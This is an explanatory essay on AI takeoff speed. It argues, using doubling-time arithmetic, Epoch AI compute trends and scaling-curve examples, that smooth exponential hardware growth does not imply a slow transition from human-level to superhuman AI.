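# Why a smooth exponential hardware trend is compatible with a fast AI takeoff

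## What smooth, sudden, slow and fast mean

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems of roughly human ability to systems far beyond it. How long it would take is one of the oldest disputes about the future of AI, with answers ranging from minutes to centuries. For decades, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by roughly the same percentage every year, and some people see this as a reason to expect a slow takeoff. They reason that if hardware improves at an even pace, AI will too, and will therefore surpass humans slowly.

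A few terms are needed to examine this. *Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, counted in single arithmetic operations. In wider use the word also covers the hardware itself, as it does for Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND. *Price-performance* is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. A quantity grows *exponentially* if it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time, and its *doubling time* is how long it takes to double. At a growth rate of g per year, the doubling time in years is

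$$D = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

Exponential growth is smooth, meaning that it has no jumps, but it can be slow or fast. The balance of a savings account that pays 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, while computing power that grows by 60% a year doubles in about 18 months.

### The inference, step by step

Written out, the argument from hardware to a slow takeoff has four lines:

1. Computing hardware improves smoothly.
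2. The ability of AI systems depends on hardware.
3. So the ability of AI systems improves smoothly.
4. So takeoff will be slow.

The confusion is in the last step. "Smooth" means that a curve has no jumps, while "slow" means that it takes a long time to get from one height to another. A little notation makes the gap plain. Let C(t) be the compute that goes into the best AI system at time t, and let ability be some function f of compute. Then ability at time t is f(C(t)), and it rises at the rate

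$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f'(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}$$

If C and f are both smooth, so is A, but smoothness doesn't limit f′(C), the ability gained per extra unit of compute. If f is steep in the region where human skill lies, AI crosses that region quickly without any jump. Line 4 depends on how steep f is, which the first three lines don't specify.

Line 3 is also doubtful, for separate reasons. Line 2 establishes only that ability depends on hardware, and a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect. For example, water on a steady burner warms evenly until it boils. Ability also depends on spending and algorithms. A company can spend ten times as much on its next system as on its last, or find a better algorithm, while price-performance improves at its usual pace. Someone could reject line 3 for these reasons and still expect a slow takeoff, with a few abrupt steps spread over half a century.

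*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) is close to a pure example of this reasoning. It cites the smooth mathematical relationships that researchers have found between compute, data and performance, and takes the lack of any break in them as evidence against an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. A chart in the article compares a steady line of observed progress with predictions of a fast takeoff, which El Louadi describes as "a much sharper, discontinuous leap". This treats fast and discontinuous as the same thing, so evidence against a leap is counted as evidence against speed. The relationships also plot performance against compute rather than time, so they can't show by themselves how fast AI will improve.

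Another of El Louadi's arguments does bear on speed. Spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. If each gain costs more than the last, progress might well slow. But the falling gains are weak evidence of a slowdown. As Sarma and colleagues note, leading models had bunched together in the high 80s on the exam, close to the score of human experts, and a test with a top mark of 100 can't keep yielding gains of 16 points.

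The savings account example above comes from a contributor to the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), who correctly used it to show that exponential growth need not bring an explosion. In the same post, the contributor replies to the objection that 1% is a low rate by saying that computing power grew by 60% a year, for a gain of about ten billion times, without fundamentally changing human existence. This reply is an argument that f has been shallow so far, at least when f measures the effect on society, and no longer an argument from smoothness. Whether f stays shallow once machines match human workers is a fair question, but the smoothness of the hardware trend has no bearing on it.

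Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) accept line 3 without accepting line 4 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans. They assume that general AI ability will rise without large jumps relative to its inputs, which they list as computation, data and research effort. They make no assumption about how fast it will rise in calendar time, because AI systems may come to do AI research themselves, which could sharply increase research effort within months. Ability might then seem to jump when plotted against the date, even though it would still be on trend when plotted against research effort. Calling progress smooth is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies what it is measured against.

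### How to measure a jump

Any real record of progress looks bumpy up close, so to decide whether a curve has jumps, we need a way to measure their size. The usual measure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that looks for evidence about AI in the history of technology. AI Impacts (2018), in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, counts an advance as a discontinuity when it pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level extrapolated from the past. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years it would have taken to make the same improvement at the earlier rate. For instance, the group sees a discontinuity of a bit over five years in the ratings of chess programs in 2007.

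For example, if chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one scored 250 points above the trend line, that would be a discontinuity of five years by this measure.

Those years measure the size of the jump in ability, and the whole five-year discontinuity happens on the day the program comes out. The number of years also depends on how steep the trend already was. The same 250 points would be worth only one year in a field that gained 250 points every year. The faster a field is moving, the larger a leap has to be to stand out, so a field could go from feeble to superhuman in three or four years without any advance that would count as a discontinuity on this measure.

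AI Impacts does not count the first appearance of a thing as a discontinuity, because any count that goes from zero to one makes infinitely many years of progress at once (their example is the number of Xootr scooters in the world on the first day of production). Katja Grace of AI Impacts explains, in a reply appended to *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, that she means one system doing much better than the system before it. A sudden improvement partway through a system's training interests her only if the finished system is also much better than its predecessor.

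AI Impacts avoids the confusion in line 4. Its page is about jumps, and it writes that an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though a fast enough loop would look much like one from the outside. AI Impacts doubts that such a loop would run very fast, because the world is full of positive feedback loops and few of them ever come to dominate. That doubt is about how feedback loops behave, so it would have to be defended on those grounds even if every trend in computing had been perfectly smooth.

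### Two questions, four answers

Whether progress has large jumps and whether it takes a long time are independent questions, and technologies have given all four combinations of answers.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| No large jumps | Firearms, from the 15th-century arquebus to the rifle | Computer-generated faces, 2014 to 2018 |
| Large jumps | Cotton ginning, 1747 to 1793 | Nuclear explosives, 1942 to 1945 |

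AI-generated faces improved quickly without an obvious sudden jump. In 2014 researchers introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, so that each pushes the other to improve. The first faces were small, blurred and black-and-white. By late 2018 the same family of methods was producing faces that could nearly pass for photographs. No single project leapt ahead of the rest. Each paper made minor improvements on the one before and used more compute. This evidence rests on looking at pictures in order of date, and a plotted score might have shown bumps. Still, it is hard to identify any one paper that caused a discontinuity.

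Early guns were slower to fire and much less accurate than crossbows. They improved in small steps over several centuries, first to the musket and then to the rifle.

Progress in removing seeds from cotton was sudden but slow, the opposite of the faces example. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 was a discontinuity of 10 to 25 years in the weight of cotton that one person could clean in a day, and finds two apparent earlier discontinuities, in 1747 and 1788. The three jumps were spread over 46 years. Progress in nuclear explosives was both sudden and fast. Physicists achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, and by the summer of 1945 there was a bomb with thousands of times the energy per kilogram of any earlier explosive.

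"Short" in this table means short compared with a human career. The best-known scale for takeoff is much stricter. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as Sarma and colleagues summarize it, calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. Four years, the span of the generated faces, would be moderate on that scale. Most people who worry about a fast takeoff today would also worry about one that lasted four years, so it helps to state the duration as well as the adjective.

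A jump in AI abilities gives no warning, while a short, smooth climb gives warning but little time to act on it. Shah and colleagues expect no large jumps relative to inputs, so they think they can test safety methods on present systems and find flawed assumptions as abilities grow. They also think the climb may be short in calendar time, so they expect to hand part of the safety work to AI, since human researchers might not keep up. A reader who takes "smooth" to mean "slow" would accept the plan to test on present systems but see no need to hand safety work to AI.

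### How "slow" came to mean "smooth"

The vocabulary is partly to blame for line 4. "Slow takeoff" once meant, roughly, a takeoff that takes a long time. An old LessWrong Wiki entry, *AI takeoff*, describes a "soft" takeoff as lasting years or decades, and Bostrom defines his three speeds by clock time. Even then, people used the labels loosely. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020), a catalogue of the competing usages, lists the economist Robin Hanson's view under "slow", in quotation marks. Hanson had denied that one AI project would outrun the rest of the world, but he also thought that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months.

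Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted a definition of takeoff speed that people could bet on, or at least check, so in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he based it on world economic output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. Barnett points out that this leaves a third possibility, which he calls "no takeoff", in which output never doubles in a year.

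Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while one that grows by 3% a year needs more than 23 years to double. His definition depends on whether growth passes through the middle rates on its way up. In the fast scenario, as he put it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. The distinction is therefore close to one about whether growth jumps, although the word "slow" suggests it is about how long takeoff lasts.

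Christiano emphasized that a slow takeoff, in his sense, means that AI has a larger effect on the world *sooner*, because weaker systems are already transforming the economy before the strongest ones exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for a sudden takeoff, objected when the two discussed the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He said the claim treats the arrival date of superintelligence as fixed, whereas he expects it to arrive later on the "slow" path than on the "fast" one. Yudkowsky is right that a fixed date is an extra assumption, but his own ordering needs one too, and neither assumption follows from smoothness alone.

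A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition can still be fast in the everyday sense. The following calculation builds on a LessWrong post called *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that world output is human output plus AI output. Hold human output at 1 and let AI output triple every year. The first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. In the four years before that, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1, and the total grew from about 1.01 to 2. That is just short of a doubling, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. Yet four years after AI output equals human output, it is 81 times as large, having grown from about 1% of human output in only eight years.

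If AI output instead rises tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is an eighth of human output (the total goes from 1.125 to 2.25). Over the previous four years, the total has grown by only about an eighth, so takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI output has followed a perfect exponential throughout. The definition therefore doesn't quite track smoothness either, because the result depends on how steep the exponential is.

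Writers later corrected how these terms were used. Barnett proposed "continuous takeoff" for development roughly in line with what one would expect from extrapolating past progress, the opposite of a discontinuity as AI Impacts defines it. His definition doesn't specify speed. In 2020 other writers on the same forums drew finer distinctions between a jump in ability and a jump in its rate of growth, and between the steepness of a curve and the calendar time it covers.

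The old usage persisted despite this. Years later, Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complained of having long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took longer. Raemon worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude that they had time, and proposed replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp". Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less time than a sharp one, because AI systems start helping with AI development early and the help compounds, whereas in a sharp takeoff they hardly contribute until near the end.

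The worry has some basis. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay by two writers outside OpenAI, compares a "slow, continuous" takeoff with a "fast, discontinuous" one and doesn't discuss the other two combinations. The writers add that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, usually speaks only of a slow takeoff, and they guess that he means one that is both slow and continuous. An online textbook from the French AI safety center CeSIA notes that people often use "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "FOOM" interchangeably, although it includes a diagram of a takeoff that is both fast and continuous, with a growth rate that keeps rising.

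"Continuous" is an imperfect word too. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name*, another LessWrong post, points out that some continuous curves are very hard to extrapolate. An S-shaped curve is hard to predict until it begins to bend, while a staircase with even steps is discontinuous but easy to predict after the first few. On this view, people on both sides want to know whether future progress will be like past progress. The answer depends on which period of the past they use for comparison. Barnett gives the example of the industrial revolution, where someone who extrapolated from the 1700s would have badly underestimated the 1800s. AI Impacts acknowledges using judgment to choose how to extrapolate, and any definition of "smooth" seems to require it. "Slow" and "fast" can be defined more plainly, as the calendar time between two stated points.

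## The arithmetic of steady doubling

If "fast" and "slow" refer to the calendar time between two points, we need to know how long a steadily growing quantity takes to get from one to the other. For some quantities, though not all, each doubling adds more than all the earlier doublings combined. People who expect a fast takeoff sometimes cite this fact, but by itself it has no bearing on speed.

### Each doubling outweighs all the earlier ones

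The classic illustration is a chessboard with one grain of wheat on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The physicist Albert Bartlett used it in an essay on the website of NPG, a US population group. Each square holds one more grain than all the earlier squares combined. For example, the fourth square holds 8 grains, while the first three hold 7 in total.

The proof takes two lines. Let S be the total for the first n squares:

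$$S = 1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-1}$$

Doubling both sides gives 2S = 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ. Subtract the first line from the second, and everything cancels except the last term of one and the first term of the other:

$$S = 2^n - 1$$

The next square holds 2ⁿ grains, which is one more than S.

Real quantities rarely double in exactly one period, so suppose that the amount added grows by a factor g each period. The same trick, multiplying by g and subtracting, gives the total of the first n periods as (gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1). The newest period adds gⁿ, so

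$$\frac{\text{newest period}}{\text{all earlier periods}} = \frac{g^n\,(g-1)}{g^n-1} \;\longrightarrow\; g-1$$

as the history gets longer. If the amount triples each period, the newest period adds twice as much as everything before it. If the amount grows by half each period, the newest adds only half as much. After a long history, then, the newest period outweighs the rest only if g is greater than 2. (At exactly 2 it wins by the single grain.) With a smaller g the claim can hold briefly at the start. At 49% growth, the second year adds 1.49 units against 1 before it, but the third adds 2.22 against 2.49, and no later year catches up.

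The condition also depends on the length of the period, so it gives no information about speed unless the period is stated. Every exponential meets it if the period is at least as long as the doubling time. A savings account at 1% earns more interest in its latest 70 years than in all the years before, but that growth is too slow to call an explosion.

Each square of the chessboard holds more than all the earlier squares combined, and this is as true of the sixth square as of the sixtieth, so an exponential has no special point at which growth takes off. The curve had the same shape in 1975, so if the present decade is unusual, the reason must be where human ability lies along the curve.

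### Quantities and ratios

A sum needs things that one can add up, such as grains, chips or arithmetic operations. Price-performance is a ratio. Adding this year's computing speed per dollar to last year's gives a meaningless number, much as it would to add the fuel economy of two cars. To turn it into a quantity of computing capacity, multiply it by spending:

$$\text{compute bought} = \text{price-performance} \times \text{spending}$$

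If spending stays level, the compute bought each year grows at the same rate as price-performance. If spending grows too, the two growth factors multiply.

The research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware and training, estimates how much buyers spent on each type of AI chip in each quarter and how much performance each dollar bought. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, spending on the chips in its data rose 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion to about $60 billion a quarter in constant 2025 dollars. The average performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period. Together, these increases raised the compute sold per quarter 40-fold, mostly because spending grew.

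The quarterly figures add up much as the doubling sum does. By this measure, the chips sold in 2025 had about two and a half times the computing power of those sold in 2023 and 2024 combined. Including older chips would hardly change the comparison, because the Nvidia and Google chips that Epoch AI counts for 2022 make up less than 2% of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

A rougher estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) supports the same conclusion. By this estimate, the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so that year's chips added about twice as much compute as already existed. The estimate measures compute in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The price-performance data give more weight to the newest chips' low-precision arithmetic, which probably explains most of the gap between the two results.

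### Growth rates in late 2026

"The hardware trend" can mean several trends with very different growth rates. The table below gives Epoch's latest rates. The last column uses the g − 1 rule to compare the newest year with all earlier years combined.

| What it counts | Growth per year | Doubling time | Newest year against all earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of leading chips at release | 37% | 2.2 years | 0.37 times, if spending is level |
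| Performance per dollar of the average AI chip purchase, since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years (21 months) | 0.49 times, if spending is level |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months | 1.5 times |
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months | 4 times |

Over one year, only the last two rates satisfy g > 2. Price-performance alone doesn't come close.

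The two price-performance figures measure different things. For the lower one, Epoch AI takes the release prices of leading data-center chips, adds a share of the server cost and adjusts for inflation. The higher one covers the whole mix of chips that people bought, weighted by spending and excluding servers. It also covers only three years. Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A short window that ends just after such a switch tends to give a high average. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the higher figure runs from 36% to 66% a year, which includes the lower figure of 37%.

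The lower figure is probably the better guide for looking far ahead. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly two and a half years across chip generations since the early 2010s, and Epoch AI's older *Trends in machine learning hardware* found 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning. (Another Epoch AI figure, 36% a year, is easy to confuse with the 37%, but it measures growth in speed per chip, regardless of price.) This is the trend people have in mind when they call hardware progress smooth. It is smooth when averaged over a decade, but from quarter to quarter it has come in spurts.

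The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the next generation of chips. The 2.5-fold rate also matches growth in spending multiplied by growth in computing power per dollar. Epoch estimates that capital spending at the largest cloud companies is growing about 70% a year, and 1.7 times 1.49 is about 2.5.

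Training compute has grown fastest. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), it has risen about 10,000-fold among the top models since 2020. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is four to six times a year, although the developers of closed models have revealed little about their training runs since early 2025. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of only about 1.4 a year for cheaper computation. Because growth factors multiply, each one's contribution is best measured in doublings. Cheaper computation accounts for a little over a fifth of the doublings, and higher spending accounts for the rest. The hardware trend behind the argument for a slow takeoff is therefore a fairly small part of the growth in compute used to train the best AI systems.

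### How long a crossing takes

Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, describes steady percentage growth in powers of 2. If compute starts at C₀ and doubles every D months, then after t months it is

$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{t/D}$$

Now take some task, and call the span from a weak human performer to the best one the *human range*. Let the *compute ratio* R be the factor by which compute must grow to carry AI from the bottom of that range to the top. The crossing ends at time T, when compute has grown by the factor R:

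$$2^{T/D} = R \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = D \times \log_2 R$$

The crossing time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. The table below gives this time for three of the doubling times above and three values of R. These values only illustrate the range of possibilities.

| | R = 4 (2 doublings) | R = 100 (6.6 doublings) | R = 10,000 (13.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 21 months (price-performance) | 3.5 years | 11.6 years | 23 years |
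| D = 9 months (chips sold) | 18 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| D = 5.2 months (training compute) | 10 months | 2.9 years | 5.8 years |

The times range from 10 months to 23 years, all on perfectly smooth exponentials. Even with the doubling time fixed at 9 months, the crossing could take 18 months or 10 years, and we couldn't predict which from any amount of data on how smooth the trend is.

Something close to the bottom right corner has already happened. Frontier training compute has risen roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, in under six years.

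Crossing time is proportional to D but grows only with the logarithm of R. A forecaster who underestimates R by a factor of ten misses 3.3 doublings, whatever R is. The crossing then takes 17 months longer than forecast at the pace of training compute, or nearly six years longer at the pace of price-performance. So people who disagree about R will disagree much more about dates if they expect compute to grow slowly.

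Which doubling time to use depends on the question. Training compute is the most relevant measure for the ability of the best system anyone has trained. The stock of chips, which in the long run grows at the same rate as sales, is the most relevant for the number of AI systems the world could run at once. Price-performance is the right measure for a buyer with a fixed budget. Someone who pictures an AI project this way, with gains coming from cheaper hardware, will use the slowest row of the table, and its times would be about a quarter longer at a rate of 37%.

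The formula assumes that D stays constant, but the fast rates can't last indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If the two companies started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would be using about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the total. Spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. Epoch argues that fourfold growth would then require spending to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

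Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year for two more years, after which spending stays level and only price-performance improves, doubling every 21 months. Compute grows 25-fold in the first two years. If crossing the human range takes a 100-fold increase in compute (R = 100), a factor of 4 remains, which takes another 3.5 years. The crossing then takes 5.5 years in total, instead of 2.9 without the slowdown. If R is 10,000, it takes about 17 years instead of 5.8. If R is 4, it takes 10 months and ends before the slowdown begins. Limits on spending are therefore a good reason to expect a slow crossing only if the human range is wide in terms of compute.

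### The savings account

The savings account that earns 1% comes from Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who wrote a series of CITP posts on the "Singularity", a supposed future moment when machine intelligence explodes. In the first, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he argues that the growth rate of machine intelligence won't literally become infinite. The obvious remaining hypothesis is ordinary exponential growth, and he uses the savings account to respond to it in the next post.

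A quantity can grow exponentially and still grow slowly, so exponential growth alone doesn't show that a change will be fast. At 1% a year, a quantity would take 140 years to rise fourfold and about 460 years to rise a hundredfold. For frontier training compute, the same increases take 10 months and 2.9 years. Both trends are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, but the line for training compute is 160 times as steep.

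The example works equally well against the claim "it's a steady exponential, so it will be slow". It shows only that exponential growth can be fast or slow, depending on D and R. Felten would probably agree about D, since he begins by explaining that exponential growth can happen at different speeds. He writes that the remarkable thing about computers is how fast they have improved, with 33 doublings in roughly fifty years, and not that the improvement was exponential.

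Because computing grew so much faster than a savings account, Felten needs a second argument. He says that people don't value computing power for its own sake, and that turning it into things they do value brings sharply diminishing returns. Each doubling can help researchers find drugs or evaluate treatments, for instance, but health improves at something more like the pace of the savings account. In this report's terms, he is claiming that R is enormous when the goal is better health. That may well be right, but making a population noticeably healthier could take far more compute than going from a mediocre medical researcher to an excellent one, and takeoff is about the second. Clinical trials, for example, would take time even if AI systems designed all of them.

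In his first post, Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments, pointing out that human population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, then 0.1% and then 1%. By Bartlett's rule of thumb, which divides 70 by the percentage growth rate, the doubling time fell from 70,000 years to 7,000, then 700 and then 70. A model that gave early humanity a fixed growth rate, like the interest rate on a savings account, would have greatly underestimated later population. Christiano accepted that growth rates can't keep rising forever. But if D shrinks during a crossing, the formula overstates how long the crossing takes. Recent hardware figures show no sign that D is shrinking, and for chips sold it has grown since 2023.

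### When more compute means more ability

The doubling sum is about compute, and it carries over to ability only if ability responds to the amount added. Suppose that each doubling of compute raises ability by the same number of points, b:

$$A = a + b\,\log_2 C$$

The newest doubling then adds more compute than all earlier doublings combined, but yields the same b points of ability as the first. Felten's example is computer chess. Over more than 30 years, the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line while computing capacity and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. AI in general shows a similar pattern, at least on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. The best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while training compute has multiplied.

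Kevin Kenny, a reader who commented on CITP's first post, gave a more everyday example. A clerk might take a minute to make a ledger entry by hand, so a punched-card machine that could make a hundred entries a second was an immense change. Nobody would notice the same hundred operations a second added to a computer that already performs a billion. In cases like this, the effect depends on the ratio of the new speed to the old, not on the amount added.

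Ability that rises in a straight line can still cross the human range quickly. If that range is H points wide and each doubling of compute adds b points, crossing it takes H/b doublings. With a doubling time of D, the crossing time is T = D × H/b. In a hypothetical game where 1,000 points separate a weak player from the champion and each doubling adds 100 points, the crossing takes ten doublings, so R, the factor by which compute must grow, is about 1,000. The crossing takes more than 17 years if compute doubles every 21 months and a little over four years if it doubles every 5.2 months, though ability rises in a straight line in both cases.

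Even the straightness of the line depends on the choice of scale. Some of Felten's readers objected, as he reports in CITP's third post, that linear gains in chess rating are exponential gains in quality. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64%, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. Linear gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in odds. But changing the scale doesn't change the dates when a program overtakes the average club player and the world champion. Crossing time is the gap between those dates, so it is a better thing to argue about than whether AI progress is "linear" or "exponential".

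The amount of compute matters directly for one use, running many copies of a system. Twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies of the same model. The computing power of new chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the latest year's chips could run about one and a half times as many copies as all the earlier chips together. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. But having more copies is not the same as having a more able system. For example, a thousand copies of a mediocre chess program will still lose to the world champion.

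## How steeply ability rises with compute

Hardware data can supply the doubling time D, but not R, the factor by which compute must grow for AI to cross the human range. R depends on the response curve, which describes how ability changes as compute grows. Three shapes of curve recur in AI research, and each produces a different pattern of AI progress from the same steady growth in compute.

### One input, three histories

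Suppose compute grows fivefold a year, the recent pace for training frontier language models, so that D is 5.2 months. With the *logarithmic* curve described earlier, where each doubling of compute adds b points, ability rises in a straight line:

$$A(t) = A(0) + \frac{b}{D}\,t$$

Chess, Felten's example, has enough data to estimate b. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compiled a record of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with about 242 more Elo points, or 73 per doubling. If its computing power grew fivefold a year, a program following that trend would gain 169 points a year, and 1,000 points in about six years. The real programs' computing power grew by only 38% a year, and at that rate gaining 1,000 points takes nearly 30 years.

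With a *power law*, ability is proportional to compute raised to some exponent α. Ability then grows exponentially, with a doubling time of D/α:

$$A(t) = A(0) \times 2^{\alpha t/D}$$

One measure of AI ability is the *time horizon*, developed by the research nonprofit METR. It is the length of software task, measured by how many hours it takes a human professional, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that the time horizon follows a power law in *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency.

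Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If algorithms became 3.5 times as efficient each year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, effective compute grew about 17.5-fold a year and doubled every 2.9 months. Dividing 2.9 by 7 gives a rough estimate of 0.4 for the exponent relating time horizon to effective compute. With no progress in algorithms, the time horizon would double every 13 months and take 5.8 years to go from one hour to 40, compared with about three years with that progress.

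With an *S-curve* in the logarithm of compute, ability stays near the floor for a long time, climbs quickly and then levels off near a ceiling. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the scores of language models on standard tests with a formula of this shape. If Q is the fraction of questions that a model gets right (after a correction for lucky guesses), then

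$$Q = e^{-K/C^{\alpha}}$$

where K and α differ from test to test. The table below puts the three curves side by side. The chess column starts from an arbitrary rating of 1,500, the time horizon grows through compute alone, and the test score uses made-up values (K = 15.4 and α = 0.5, with compute counted in multiples of its starting level).

| Years | Compute | Logarithmic: chess rating | Power law: time horizon | S-curve: test score |
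|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,500 | 1 hour | 0% |
| 2 | 25 | 1,838 | 3.6 hours | 5% |
| 4 | 625 | 2,177 | 13 hours | 54% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 2,515 | 48 hours | 88% |
| 8 | 390,625 | 2,853 | 172 hours | 98% |

The last column reaches only 5% in the first two years, then rises to 54% in the next two, although compute grows 25-fold in each period.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) shows the whole S-curve in a single set of experiments. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. With too little compute, the networks played no better than random. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points, until the networks played perfectly. Jones had wondered whether performance would show spikes, which might mean that a network had learned some key insight, but found none.

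The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. Each step up in size raised the compute needed for perfect play sevenfold, an increase that takes about 15 months at the pace of frontier training. Yet a single slope fitted the rise in ability with compute on all seven boards. Harder tasks delayed the rise without making it more gradual, so a long period of low ability is poor evidence that ability will rise slowly once it starts to improve.

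The ceiling is also hard to detect in advance, because the middle of an S-curve looks much like a straight line. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested both shapes on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and earns a reward for right answers, and found that both fitted the observed range well. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses the S-curve for the same kind of training, in line with earlier work on scores that have an upper limit. But that limit comes from the test, so a system that scores 100% may still have a lot to learn about harder problems.

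### The argument from brains

The usual argument that R is small comes from evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and only humans build telescopes. If brain size is a fair proxy for compute, only two doublings separate chimpanzees from humans, which would take ten months at the rate training compute grows. AI Impacts also describes a version of the argument that compares humans with each other. Brain size correlates with intelligence and varies only a little between people, yet people differ enormously in their ability to, say, develop new theories in physics.

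Brain size is a loose stand-in for training compute, though. It is arguably more like the number of parameters in a neural network, the adjustable values that training sets. Developers often increase the training data in step with the parameters, in which case a network four times as large takes about 16 times the compute to train. That is four doublings, which take 21 months, so the curve would still be steep.

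In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues for a fast takeoff but rejects the simple version of the brain argument. He thinks most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are "almost certainly algorithmic". Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if quadrupling the size of the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human one, *Homo sapiens* would probably have evolved much sooner. He doesn't rely on variation among people either. The correlation between brain size and IQ is only about 0.3, childhood nutrition may explain part of it, and the mathematician John von Neumann did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size.

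Yudkowsky keeps a weaker claim, that more thinking did not bring sharply diminishing returns. Human intelligence evolved over five million years of improving algorithms and did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size. Brains grew as the algorithms improved, even though they use a lot of energy (about 20% of the body's total in humans). If returns had diminished sharply, a more efficient brain should have shrunk and done the same work with less energy.

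He concedes that this gives very little quantitative information about larger brains with the *same* algorithms, which is what is needed to estimate R for hardware alone. If he is right about algorithms, the human range might be easy to cross with better software and only a little more hardware, and the hardware trend would then be a poor guide to takeoff speed.

AI Impacts has two other replies. First, evolution selected for the short-term ability to get by physically and socially, not for the things humans are proud of, and it is unclear that humans are disproportionately better at getting by than earlier hominids were. Chimpanzees are bad at physics partly because evolution never selected them for it. If engineers set out to build a physicist with a chimpanzee-sized brain, it might be only somewhat worse than a human, and ability would then rise much less steeply between the two brain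 sizes than it appears to. Second, language may explain a lot of human success, since it lets groups pool what their members learn.

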